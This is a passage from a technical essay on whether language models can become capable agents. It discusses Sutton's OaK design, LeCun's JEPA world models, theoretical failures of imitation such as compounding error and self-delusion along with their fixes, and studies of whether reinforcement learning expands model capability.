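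The proof also bears on what language models can do. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A person still kept the larger project on track, so this is not the unaided work that Byrnes said LLMs would never do. But Byrnes also predicted that LLMs would help in the search for a new kind of AI only as software tools and search engines do, which is now much harder to believe. Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a program can check each step. A new learning algorithm has no such checker, though researchers can at least run it and see how well it learns.

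His remarks from mid-2026 hold up less well. He wrote then that AlphaZero had surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs, whereas an LLM absorbs what people have built and RL adjusts it slightly at the end. As evidence, he said mathematicians could quickly understand the latest AI results using concepts they already had. Nobody can yet understand the Riemann proof that way, so his observation no longer holds in general. The proof's length doesn't settle whether it uses new concepts, since its 17 million lines could all be familiar steps.

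### Learning from consequences

Sutton and Silver focus on lasting learning and on systems having their own goals. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued that AI has used up much of the human data worth learning from, and that the largest gains will come from systems that learn by acting. Their agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, unlike a chatbot, which has separate conversations. It would act on the world through instruments and machines as well as text, learn to predict how the world responds to its actions, and use those predictions to plan.

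The change Silver and Sutton care about most is basing rewards on the consequences of a model's actions. When a person rates a model's answer before anyone has acted on it, the model can learn only what the rater already recognises as good. A fitness coach's reward might instead depend on the user's heart rate and hours of sleep, so that it could discover a programme that no expert would have approved in advance. The user would still choose the goal, and a learned reward function would translate it into measurements. Silver and Sutton argue similarly that a model trained to imitate how people reasoned 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and that only contact with the world could correct it.

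In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that LLMs have no goal in the sense that matters, because predicting the next token doesn't change anything in the outside world. They learn what a person would say, whereas an agent has to learn what will happen. Patel suggested that imitation could still provide a useful starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed, because in his view nothing in text prediction defines the right thing to say or do, so there is nothing to check the supposed knowledge against. By 2026 he saw a larger role for language models, which he considers roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, also defend what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations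 always need updating and its training never ends.

Sutton's design for such an agent is called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking to the door until one reaches it. The knowledge is a set of predictions about where each option leads. The agent does all of the following continually and in parallel:

1. It learns which actions bring reward, and how much reward to expect from each situation.
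2. It constructs new features, meaning aspects of its situation that it can detect, out of those it already has.
3. It ranks the features by how useful they are.
4. It sets itself a subproblem for each highly ranked feature, which is to bring that feature about.
5. It learns an option that solves each subproblem.
6. It learns a model of each option, which predicts the resulting situation and the reward along the way.
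7. It plans with these models, reasoning in large steps instead of single movements.
8. It keeps track of what has proved useful and discards the rest.

In step 4 the agent looks for behaviour that maximises

reward on the way + value of the final situation + κ × strength of the feature at the end

where κ sets how much the agent wants the feature. The first two terms prevent it from chasing the feature at any price. For an agent running a café, one feature might be fresh bread on the counter at opening time. The agent would learn an ordering routine that usually achieves this without wasting much money, then learn what the routine costs and how often it fails, and could then plan a week using the routine as a single step. The bread would become a goal because the agent's own experience had shown that it mattered. Useful subgoals could in turn supply new features, so in principle the agent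 could keep forming more abstract goals without anyone designing them.

OaK is a research plan, and some of its steps have no reliable method yet. One of these is constructing good features, which is an old unsolved problem. The plan also requires neural networks that can keep learning indefinitely without losing what they have already learned. Sutton says this is achievable, but present networks do it badly.

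In July 2026 Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to pursue these ideas. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton described current deep learning as "weak and inefficient". The lab aims to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the power of a human brain. Silver's much better-funded company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion and is committed to reaching superintelligence through RL, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Several of its new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that learned to play the video game StarCraft II. The company confirmed those hires to Kahn in September but declined to say more. The public evidence for its approach still comes mostly from older systems such as AlphaZero.

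One of the best examples in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is also a reason to doubt that experience has to replace imitation. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems, began with a pretrained language model and about 100,000 human-written formal proofs. RL then generated about 100 million more through interaction with a proof checker. Learning from experience was crucial, but AlphaProof started from human text. A system that acts at random will never found a company, so RL would have no success to strengthen. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play millions of games. If Sutton is right that no simulator can match the real world, an agent that starts from nothing must make most of its mistakes there, where they are slow and expensive.

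Sutton can point out that animals learn in the real world without reading anything, but evolution has given them bodies, drives and instincts that already work fairly well. His case that learning should continue throughout an agent's life is much stronger than his case against starting with text.

### Planning with a world model

LeCun's objection concerns execution, especially planning. He thinks an agent should choose its actions by predicting their consequences, using a model of the world learned mostly from observation. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that LeCun explained his departure from Meta in these terms in July 2026 and again called LLMs a dead end. His new company, AMI, develops such world models.

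LeCun set out the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A perception module turns what the system senses into an internal description of the current state, s₀. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions. The world model F then predicts the state that each action will lead to:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t))

A cost module scores the predicted states. The designers fix one part of it, which defines what the system should pursue or avoid, and another part learns to estimate costs that lie further ahead. The actor adjusts its proposed actions to minimize the total predicted cost. The system then carries out the first action or the first few and repeats the process from the new state. Another module, the configurator, adapts the others to the task at hand. The goal is explicit in the cost module, and the system can spend longer on harder decisions. An LLM can write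 out a plan and reconsider it, but it has no separate part that searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost.

The hard part is learning F. Much of what happens in a video, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable and irrelevant to any decision, so a model that tries to predict every pixel wastes its effort. LeCun made this point again in a September 2026 talk, Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reports, calling pixel prediction a false problem. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E converts both the present and the future into compact descriptions, and a predictor P tries to get from one to the other. In simple form the training error is

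‖P(E(present), action) − E(future)‖²

The encoder can leave out the leaves. But it could also describe everything identically, which would reduce the error to zero without teaching it anything. This failure is called collapse, and much of the research on JEPA is about preventing it.

The most relevant demonstration so far is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta published in 2025. They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to teach it how actions change a scene. It could then control arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. Given a picture of the desired result, it successfully picked up and placed objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is real planning with a learned model, but only over a few seconds and with simple objects. AMI had raised $1.03 billion by late May 2026, but later work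 has not overcome these limits. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle at that time supported JEPA's training target but also showed that current models are brittle.

V-JEPA 2 makes it hard to cite LeCun as proof that agency cannot be a thin layer. The model learned nearly everything by passive prediction, and a tiny amount of action data then made it useful for control. The proportions are very similar to those of pretraining followed by a little post-training. LeCun disagrees with the language-model companies largely about what a system should predict and how it should choose actions, and much less about whether most learning can happen before the system acts.

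A defender of language models can also argue that they already have world models of a sort, such as the record of full and empty beakers that Belinda Li and colleagues found. A reasoning model can describe the likely results of two plans and pick the better one. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines agency much as LeCun does, requiring an agent to generate actions, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat doesn't qualify because its designers built in the relationship between heating and temperature, and it has no model of its own. The definition doesn't require a system to learn the relationship from video. Whether language models represent it well enough probably depends on the field. LeCun's doubts are most convincing for robots. Founding a software company happens largely through text and screens, so LLM agents could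 become very capable at office work even if he is right about the physical world.

### Where the agent is

The same dispute can be framed as a question about where an agent's abilities are located. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) distinguishes "agentic" systems, whose competence comes from workflows that engineers have built around them, from "agentive" ones, whose abilities arise within the system itself. It examines goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. In a typical agent today, a person supplies the goal, a prompt supplies the identity and a scaffold controls what the model remembers. The paper's account treats such a system as automation, however impressive its results. The distinction is mostly about whether a system has lasting learning and its own goals, though it also covers execution as part of decision-making.

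The paper proposes an agent design called the Goal-Identity-Configurator, which would break its goals into smaller ones, revise its identity over time and regulate itself through a learned configurator. It would reason by simulation and direct its own learning from real and simulated experience. This combines much of what Sutton and LeCun want. But its world model is trained separately, so "internal" cannot mean that everything belongs to a single network. Someone has to decide which components count as the system and which count as scaffolding, because the design alone does not determine this.

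Other definitions avoid the problem by looking at what the whole system does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines the agent as the organised loop of behaviour that a model, its tools and its memory jointly make possible. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) counts a system as agentic if it persists over time, acts autonomously, pursues goals and operates in an open environment. An LLM with a good scaffold can meet both definitions. The boundary between model and scaffold has also moved before, when developers trained models to reason step by step, which users had first prompted them to do.

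Still, whether an ability is in the model or the scaffold matters when the work changes. If engineers have written a stock list, an ordering schedule and a set of warnings for a café agent, they may have to write new ones before it can run a bookshop. A human manager who changed jobs would need a few weeks and some help from colleagues. Measuring how much the engineers have to rebuild for each new job would be a better test of agency than asking where an ability is located. It would also quantify the difference that Byrnes has found hard to turn into predictions.

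## Can a predictor be turned into an agent? What theory says

The simplest way to turn a predictor into an agent is to give it the premise that things went well, have it predict what the person in charge did next, and take that action. A model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can play chess this way, and a model trained on enough text about founding companies might found one. The disputes between Sutton, LeCun and the language-model companies are hard to settle in general, but in small artificial settings researchers can prove what goes wrong with this method and what fixes it.

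### Acting out success

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used this technique, called goal conditioning, to build an agent in *Decision Transformer*. They wrote each record of play as a sequence that gave, at every step, the total reward still to come, the current state and the player's action. They then trained a transformer to predict the actions. To use it as an agent, they entered a high number for the reward still to come, carried out the action the model predicted, subtracted any reward earned from that number and repeated.

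This worked surprisingly well. In one example, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on random walks through a network of points, yet it produced the shortest paths when they asked for the highest possible reward. On tests with simulated walking robots, the model averaged 74.7 points, where 100 is an expert's score. A leading RL method for learning from fixed records averaged 63.9, and plain imitation averaged 46.4. On one of four Atari games, the model did much worse than the RL method, scoring 15 against 104.

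By the rules of probability, a goal-conditioned model chooses its actions like this:

p(action | state, success) = p(action | state) × p(success | state, action) / p(success | state)

All the terms on the right are frequencies in the records. The model favours an action if people often took it and success often followed. But an action can be common among successes without being a good choice.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show this with an example of two slot machines. The good one pays out 99% of the time and the bad one 1% of the time, but the players in the records rarely tried the good one. Of 10,000 rounds, they played 9,900 on the bad machine and won 99. They played the other 100 on the good machine and also won 99. Half the recorded wins came from each machine, so a model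 that imitates the winning rounds will choose the bad machine half the time and win only half its rounds. Anyone who also counted the losses would choose the good machine and win 99% of the time. More records of the same kind don't help, because the wins would still be split evenly between the machines.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that goal conditioning finds a nearly optimal strategy if the world is nearly deterministic, the records include enough examples of the desired result, and the user asks for the right result. Simulated robots and Atari games are close to deterministic, which helps explain the good scores. Even then, the method cannot in general join the good first half of one record to the good second half of another.

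*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows the same problem in a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048. A goal-conditioned transformer won about 57% of its games, and using twenty times as much data made no difference. Paster and colleagues then grouped the records by behaviour, in a way that carried no information about luck, and replaced each record's result with its group's average. A model trained on these averages won 81%. So better use of the old records can fix the luck problem without new experience, provided the system can learn a reasonably good model of how the game behaves.

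Business is much less predictable than an Atari game. A language model prompted to act as a successful founder will draw on accounts of reckless bets that paid off, and people who made the same bets and lost wrote about them less often. The risk of copying such bets is a strong objection to having a model imitate success directly. The objection is much weaker if the model reasons first, because current models are also trained on text about survivorship bias and can estimate the odds before they choose.

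### How small mistakes add up

Imitation can also fail when the expert is excellent and the outcome doesn't depend on luck. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator's losses can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations that the expert gets into, the imitator departs from the expert's choice at an average rate of ε per step. One wrong action may lead to a situation that appears in none of the expert's records. The imitator has learned nothing about what to do there, so in the worst case every step from then on costs 1. The chance of a first mistake at some point is at most ε × T, adding up the chances for each step, and a mistake can spoil at most T steps. Therefore

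extra cost ≤ εT × T = εT²

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100 this comes to 10, a tenth of the largest possible cost, even though the imitator agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time. Reaching 10 requires all the mistakes to fall on the first step. If they are spread evenly, the worst case is about 5, and it still grows with the square of T.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

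1. Train the imitator on the expert's records.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and return to step 2.

The imitator now learns what to do after its own mistakes. Suppose its error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, and that a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To compare the two, start with the expert doing the whole task and hand over one more step at a time to the imitator. Each handover adds at most uε, and there are T of them, so

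extra cost ≤ uεT

With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, this is 0.1 instead of 10.

The comparison assumes that the imitator can get its error rate just as low in its own, messier situations, and that mistakes are easy to recover from. A café agent that orders too much bread loses some money and can order correctly the next day, so u is small. If it signs a ruinous lease, even an expert may be unable to rescue the business, so u can be as large as T and the bound goes back up to 10.

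The quadratic bound applies to language models less directly than people often assume when they cite it as a reason these models can't become agents. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out that ε can shrink as tasks get longer, because a longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from. Suppose the imitator trains with the logarithmic loss, the loss used in pretraining, and applies the same parameters at every step. If the network can represent the expert exactly, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T, even when the imitator learns from fixed records. DAgger then has no general advantage. In tests on simulated walking and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse on longer tasks, as the theory predicts.

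Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that if the network can't represent the expert, errors can build up with length again. This holds in the worst case for any training objective that adds up errors token by token, including the kind DAgger uses. One common reason for the mismatch is that the expert acted on information the imitator doesn't have. This is normal for a model learning from text, because people leave out much of what they know.

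Experiments with language-model agents give the theory partial support. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in several ways, then had each version continue from the same attempts in which the original model had already made a mistake. The version trained on the model's own mistakes, with corrections from a stronger model, recovered most often. A version trained only on the stronger model's runs beat one trained only on its own runs when both started a task from the beginning, but it lost most of that advantage when they had to recover from a mistake.

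Compounding error doesn't explain everything. In the training method that *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) examines, a student model acts and a stronger teacher scores each token. When the teacher took over late in the task, at the points where the two disagreed most, it did better than the student in every environment. So the teacher was not lost in the situations the student had reached. It knew how to recover, but its token-by-token scores weren't enough to teach the student how. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points to another problem, which is that the stronger model also makes mistakes on long tasks with tools. DAgger was designed for tasks like robot control, where an expert can judge each situation on its own and is reliably right.

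### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Missing information also causes what *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls self-delusion. In its example, one box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that experts open each box half the time and always find the prize. If it then picks box 1 at random, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the true chance is one half. It does so because everyone in the records who opened box 1 found the prize.

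The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert's knowledge caused it. The model's choice was random, so it is evidence of nothing. To get this right, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, a term from the mathematics of causation for setting something from outside, written do(a). If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model sees afterwards, the two calculations are:

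deluded: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)

correct: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the factor p(a | θ), which counts the action as a clue.

The effect can get worse over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run of 20 rounds, the deluded imitator played the same wrong machine 19 times and won only five rounds. It didn't learn from losing because the deluded calculation counts choosing a machine as six-to-one evidence that it is the best, compared with any other single machine, and a loss as only three-to-one evidence against. Each losing round therefore doubles the odds that the machine is the best one. The deluded imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When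 the calculation treated its choices as interventions, the imitator found the best machine in all three.

For a language model, the hidden fact may be who is acting. In the equation Andreas used, the next word depends on an estimate of the author based on the text so far. A model working as an agent has written much of that text itself. If it writes one careless line of code, that line is evidence of a careless programmer, which makes further careless code more likely.

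The effect is small when the model's input makes the hidden fact obvious, for instance because the user has fully described the situation. Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues suggest letting the model act, asking an expert what they would have done, and training the model on the answer. This resembles DAgger but addresses a different problem. DAgger would not help an imitator that already matched the expert perfectly, but even a perfect predictor of the records is subject to self-delusion, regardless of its size or how much data it has seen.

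### Practice on the model's own attempts

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can also correct itself without an expert, by training on its own attempts and their results. It considers self-delusion and a related failure it calls predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses its moves as though someone less capable will make the later ones.

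They illustrate this with a card game. In each of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they play next, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a model is trained on games by players who choose at random. One game in eight is won with three diamonds. Half of all games start with a heart and half of those win, which is one game in four. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and a model that imitates the winning games will do the same two-thirds of the time. If it started with a diamond, it would play two more and win every time. It usually starts with a heart instead because most players in its data who started with a diamond later played a heart and lost.

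This matters for ambitious projects such as founding a company, which succeed only if many later steps go well. A model that evaluates such a plan by how most people would carry it out will be too cautious, even if it could carry the plan out itself.

The repair is to let the model play, train it on the games it wins, and repeat. In the card game, each repetition doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from one in three to one in two, then two in three, then four in five. The procedure also works on the two slot machines. A model that picks the good machine half the time will pick it 99% of the time after one repetition, because the records of its own play no longer over-represent the bad one. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this forever leads to an optimal strategy. Their proof requires a finite number of situations, actions and steps, a final result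 of success or failure, and a starting model that gives every action some chance.

They tested both repairs on small transformers. In a padlock game, a player flips 15 switches to match a secret code. The first ten positions never change, and the last five are new in every game. The training records came from experts who knew the whole code and never needed a second try, so the model learned to predict that the lock would open after its own guesses too. Training on its own attempts, with failures correctly labelled, cut the measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A third model, trained only on random play, reached 0.05%. Imitation supplied nearly all the skill here. Practice mostly taught the model to recognise when it had failed, which lets a player try again but is far from a new ability.

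Practice improved actual play more in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Douglas and colleagues trained a model on all 255,168 possible games and had it play the part of the winner against an opponent who moved at random. When it went first, it averaged 0.71 points per game, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. Two rounds of training on its own games raised this to 0.83, with most of the gain in the first round. A perfect player would win nearly every game against such an opponent, so the model was still well short of that. Its measured incoherence fell at first and then rose again. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit, but it leaves open whether the theory explains the improvement.

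Reinforcement learning also trains language models on their own outputs, so it may already be making the same repair in current agents. Douglas and colleagues suggest this as one reason such training helps, though they didn't test it on a full-scale language model.

### Why a world model isn't enough

LeCun objects that language models lack a model of what actions cause. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent must have such a model, whatever its design.

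Their theorem is about an agent that receives goals and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals that the agent has to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and each must be reachable from every other. Its rules must not change, and there must be at least two actions. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out an estimate of P with an error of at most

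√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent does 90% as well as possible on goals with 11 subgoals, its choices reveal the probability of an event that happens half the time to within about 0.24. With 101 subgoals, the error falls to about 0.07. So an agent that can manage longer tasks must contain a more accurate model.

The proof involves giving an agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which it pursues. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so enough of these choices narrow down the probability. Richens and colleagues tried this with agents in a random environment of 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but their choices still revealed a fairly accurate model of the environment as long as they did well on average. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results,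 because they need no world model. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

By the theorem, an agent must have a world model, but a language model with a good enough world model isn't necessarily an agent. A program that knows the rules of chess can predict the effect of every move perfectly and still have no way to choose a good one. Richens and colleagues note that a system could have a world model and still fail because it plans badly. With a goal and unlimited planning, an accurate model would be enough in principle, so the gap between predicting and acting could turn out to be small. But planning over thousands of steps can require an enormous amount of computation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) also treats decision-making and world modelling as separate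 abilities, argues that a general agent needs both, and explores ways to combine them.

A predictor may not have the right kind of world model either. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean a model of what happens when the agent acts, but pretraining teaches what happened after other people acted for their own reasons. The model in the two-box example predicts the records perfectly but is wrong about the result of its own choice. Text contains many explanations of causes and reports of experiments, so a language model can learn much of this without acting. Where the text leaves out people's reasons for acting, the model has to act and observe the result, or learn from someone who can explain those reasons.

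The theory therefore supports part of Sutton's case. Imitation alone falls short, and a bigger network trained on more of the same data won't always fix that. The most general known fix is to have the model act and learn from the results. But this changes the training, not the architecture. Douglas and colleagues used the same transformers throughout, and DAgger works with any network that learns from labelled examples. None of these results requires training from scratch either, and in the padlock game the model trained that way did by far the worst.

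The proofs don't establish how much practice is enough, and the thin-layer view depends on that. In the card game, a few repetitions are enough. A model that would succeed at founding a large company once in a billion attempts would also improve with unlimited practice, but no developer could wait for its first success. Better pretraining should make early successes more common, so the practice needed may shrink as base models improve, but the proofs don't establish how quickly.

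## Does reinforcement learning create agentic skill or bring out what is there?

When Douglas and colleagues repaired their small predictors by practice, each round made winning behaviour more common, but the starting model had to produce it occasionally. If RL on language models works the same way, pretraining limits what an agent can do and RL makes the ability usable. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says roughly that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. But RL might also build skills that the base model lacks, in which case even a perfect measure of pretraining would miss part of what makes an agent capable.

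### Telling reliability from new ability

An agent that used to complete 30% of its tasks and now completes 60% may have learned to do new things, or it may do the same things more consistently. Researchers try to separate these by giving the model many attempts at each problem. The score pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

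pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly, so in practice researchers run n attempts, count the c successes, and work out how likely a random selection of k attempts is to include one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that succeeds in 4 of 64 attempts has a pass@1 of about 6% and a pass@8 of about 42%.

Suppose that on a 100-problem test, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the other 20. RL run A raises the chance to 60% on 70 of the 80 problems but lowers it to zero on the remaining ten. RL run B leaves the chance at 5% on all 80 and gives the model a 5% chance on ten of the 20 it couldn't solve before.

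| Model | Average solved with one attempt | Average solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 79.5 |
| After run A | 42 | 70 |
| After run B | 4.5 | 89.5 |

Run A produces by far the more useful model, and an ordinary accuracy score would show only that advantage. But run B alone has expanded the capability boundary, which is the set of problems a model solves at least once given very many attempts. The thin-layer view predicts that real RL runs will mostly resemble A.

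### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on automatically checked problems. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models were clearly ahead with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version with 128 attempts each.

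Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the RL-trained model's solutions. It was high, so the base model could have produced them itself, though less often. In these experiments, RL on the model's own attempts mostly taught it to choose among solutions it could already produce, while fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning expanded the range of problems it could solve.

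Some correct answers in the mathematics results may be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American competition that these studies often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand and found at least one sound solution for most of them. Luck is also less of a concern in coding, where a program rarely passes its tests by chance. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted a correct answer only if a second model also judged the reasoning to be correct, RL-trained models stayed ahead of their base models on competition mathematics even with a large number of attempts.

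The finding also comes from particular training runs, most of which were short by later standards and used problems the base model already had a fair chance of solving. Such runs put little pressure on a model to learn new skills, because it can earn plenty of reward by solving those problems more consistently.

### Longer training and combined skills

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tested a longer run. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and trained it for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept the model from drifting too far from a reference copy, which they replaced from time to time so that learning could continue. Pass@1 rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 on logic puzzles.

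On some mathematics tests, pass@k stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. It rose most on tasks where the starting model was weakest, such as boxnet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes across a grid to their targets, which was not in the training data. The starting model failed at boxnet however many attempts it had, while the trained model could often solve it. This is good evidence that long RL runs can do more than make a model more reliable at what it could already do. But the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might have solved boxnet before any RL. Some of the gain on such puzzles may also come from learning to give answers in an unusual format.

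Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) had better control over what their model already knew because they invented the skills it had to learn. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they made up functions with meaningless names that change a string of letters. They taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct what each function does, then hid the definitions and used RL on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. Afterwards the model could also handle unfamiliar chains of three or more functions. Neither RL on single functions nor fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same two-function problems produced this ability. The chaining skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, provided the model already knew the basic operations.

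Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2025) chose families of programming problems that a model had never solved in 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions would not have helped at first, since every attempt would have scored zero. They therefore began by rewarding partial progress. After a long stretch with almost no success, accuracy jumped to nearly 100% in some families. The trained models could recombine what they had learned but remained weak on variants that needed a very different approach.

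RL can train a model to do things that its starting version can't do in a realistic number of attempts. In these experiments, it did so by combining skills the model already had, or with the help of rewards that people designed to guide it. Much human learning probably works this way too. The results are evidence against the claim that RL adds nothing, but they don't show that RL could build competence without pretraining.

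### Two searches in a row

None of these experiments quite tests agents, because the models mostly wrote out answers without acting on an environment and seeing the results. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for interaction with PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. Some questions can't be answered in a single round, however many attempts the agent makes. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to look up the director and then use the name in a second search.

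They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, and trained it in two ways on the same 200 questions:

- The imitation-tuned version learned from 200 expert records of searching and answering, which Zhai and colleagues built from notes on which paragraphs contained the evidence.
- The RL-trained version made its own attempts, eight per question in each of ten passes through the data, and earned a reward only when its final answer matched the correct one.

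All three versions attempted 100 problems of each of three kinds, 64 times per problem. The mathematics problems allowed no searching and served as a control. The comparison questions needed two independent searches, and the bridge questions needed two searches in sequence. On both kinds of search question, the agent could search up to five times among ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant.

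| Problems solved at least once, out of 100 | Untrained | Imitation-tuned | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what agents can do on tasks that require gathering information step by step. Their evidence is that on the bridge questions, the RL-trained model gained on the untrained model as the number of attempts increased, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. With one attempt, the untrained model was slightly ahead, at 36.3% against 33.5%. The two were even at about four attempts, and at 64 the RL-trained model led by four points.

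Those four points are weak evidence. The RL-trained model solved five bridge questions that the untrained model missed, and the reverse happened on one. If RL had no effect and each of these six questions was equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. In the mathematics control, three problems moved in each direction, which suggests a similar amount of noise. Oddly, 1,000 steps of RL also left the model slightly worse at answering bridge questions on the first try, although RL usually improves first-try accuracy. A more successful run might have produced a different pattern.

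The comparison between RL and imitation is stronger. Of the ten bridge questions that only one of the two models solved, the RL-trained model solved nine. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Both models had learned from the same questions, so the difference must come from how they learned. Imitation likely did worse because it made the model's searches less varied. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the untrained model produced about 40 different sequences of searches on average, the RL-trained model about 45 and the imitation-tuned model about 15. Yue and colleagues found that imitation expanded the range of problems a model could solve, but their imitators learned from a stronger model's full reasoning, which is much richer than the records assembled from notes used here. LIMI's examples were closer to those of Yue and colleagues because they also came from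 a strong model at work.

The word "never" is also a problem. Zhai and colleagues write that RL let the agent solve problems outside the untrained model's reach "at any sampling budget", but they tried only 64 attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail 64 times in a row slightly more than half the time. With unlimited attempts, a language model would eventually write any answer, because it gives every possible string of tokens at least a minute probability. Strictly speaking, then, no training method could expand the range of problems a model can solve. Researchers can measure whether a solution goes from hopelessly rare to reasonably likely, which is a matter of degree.

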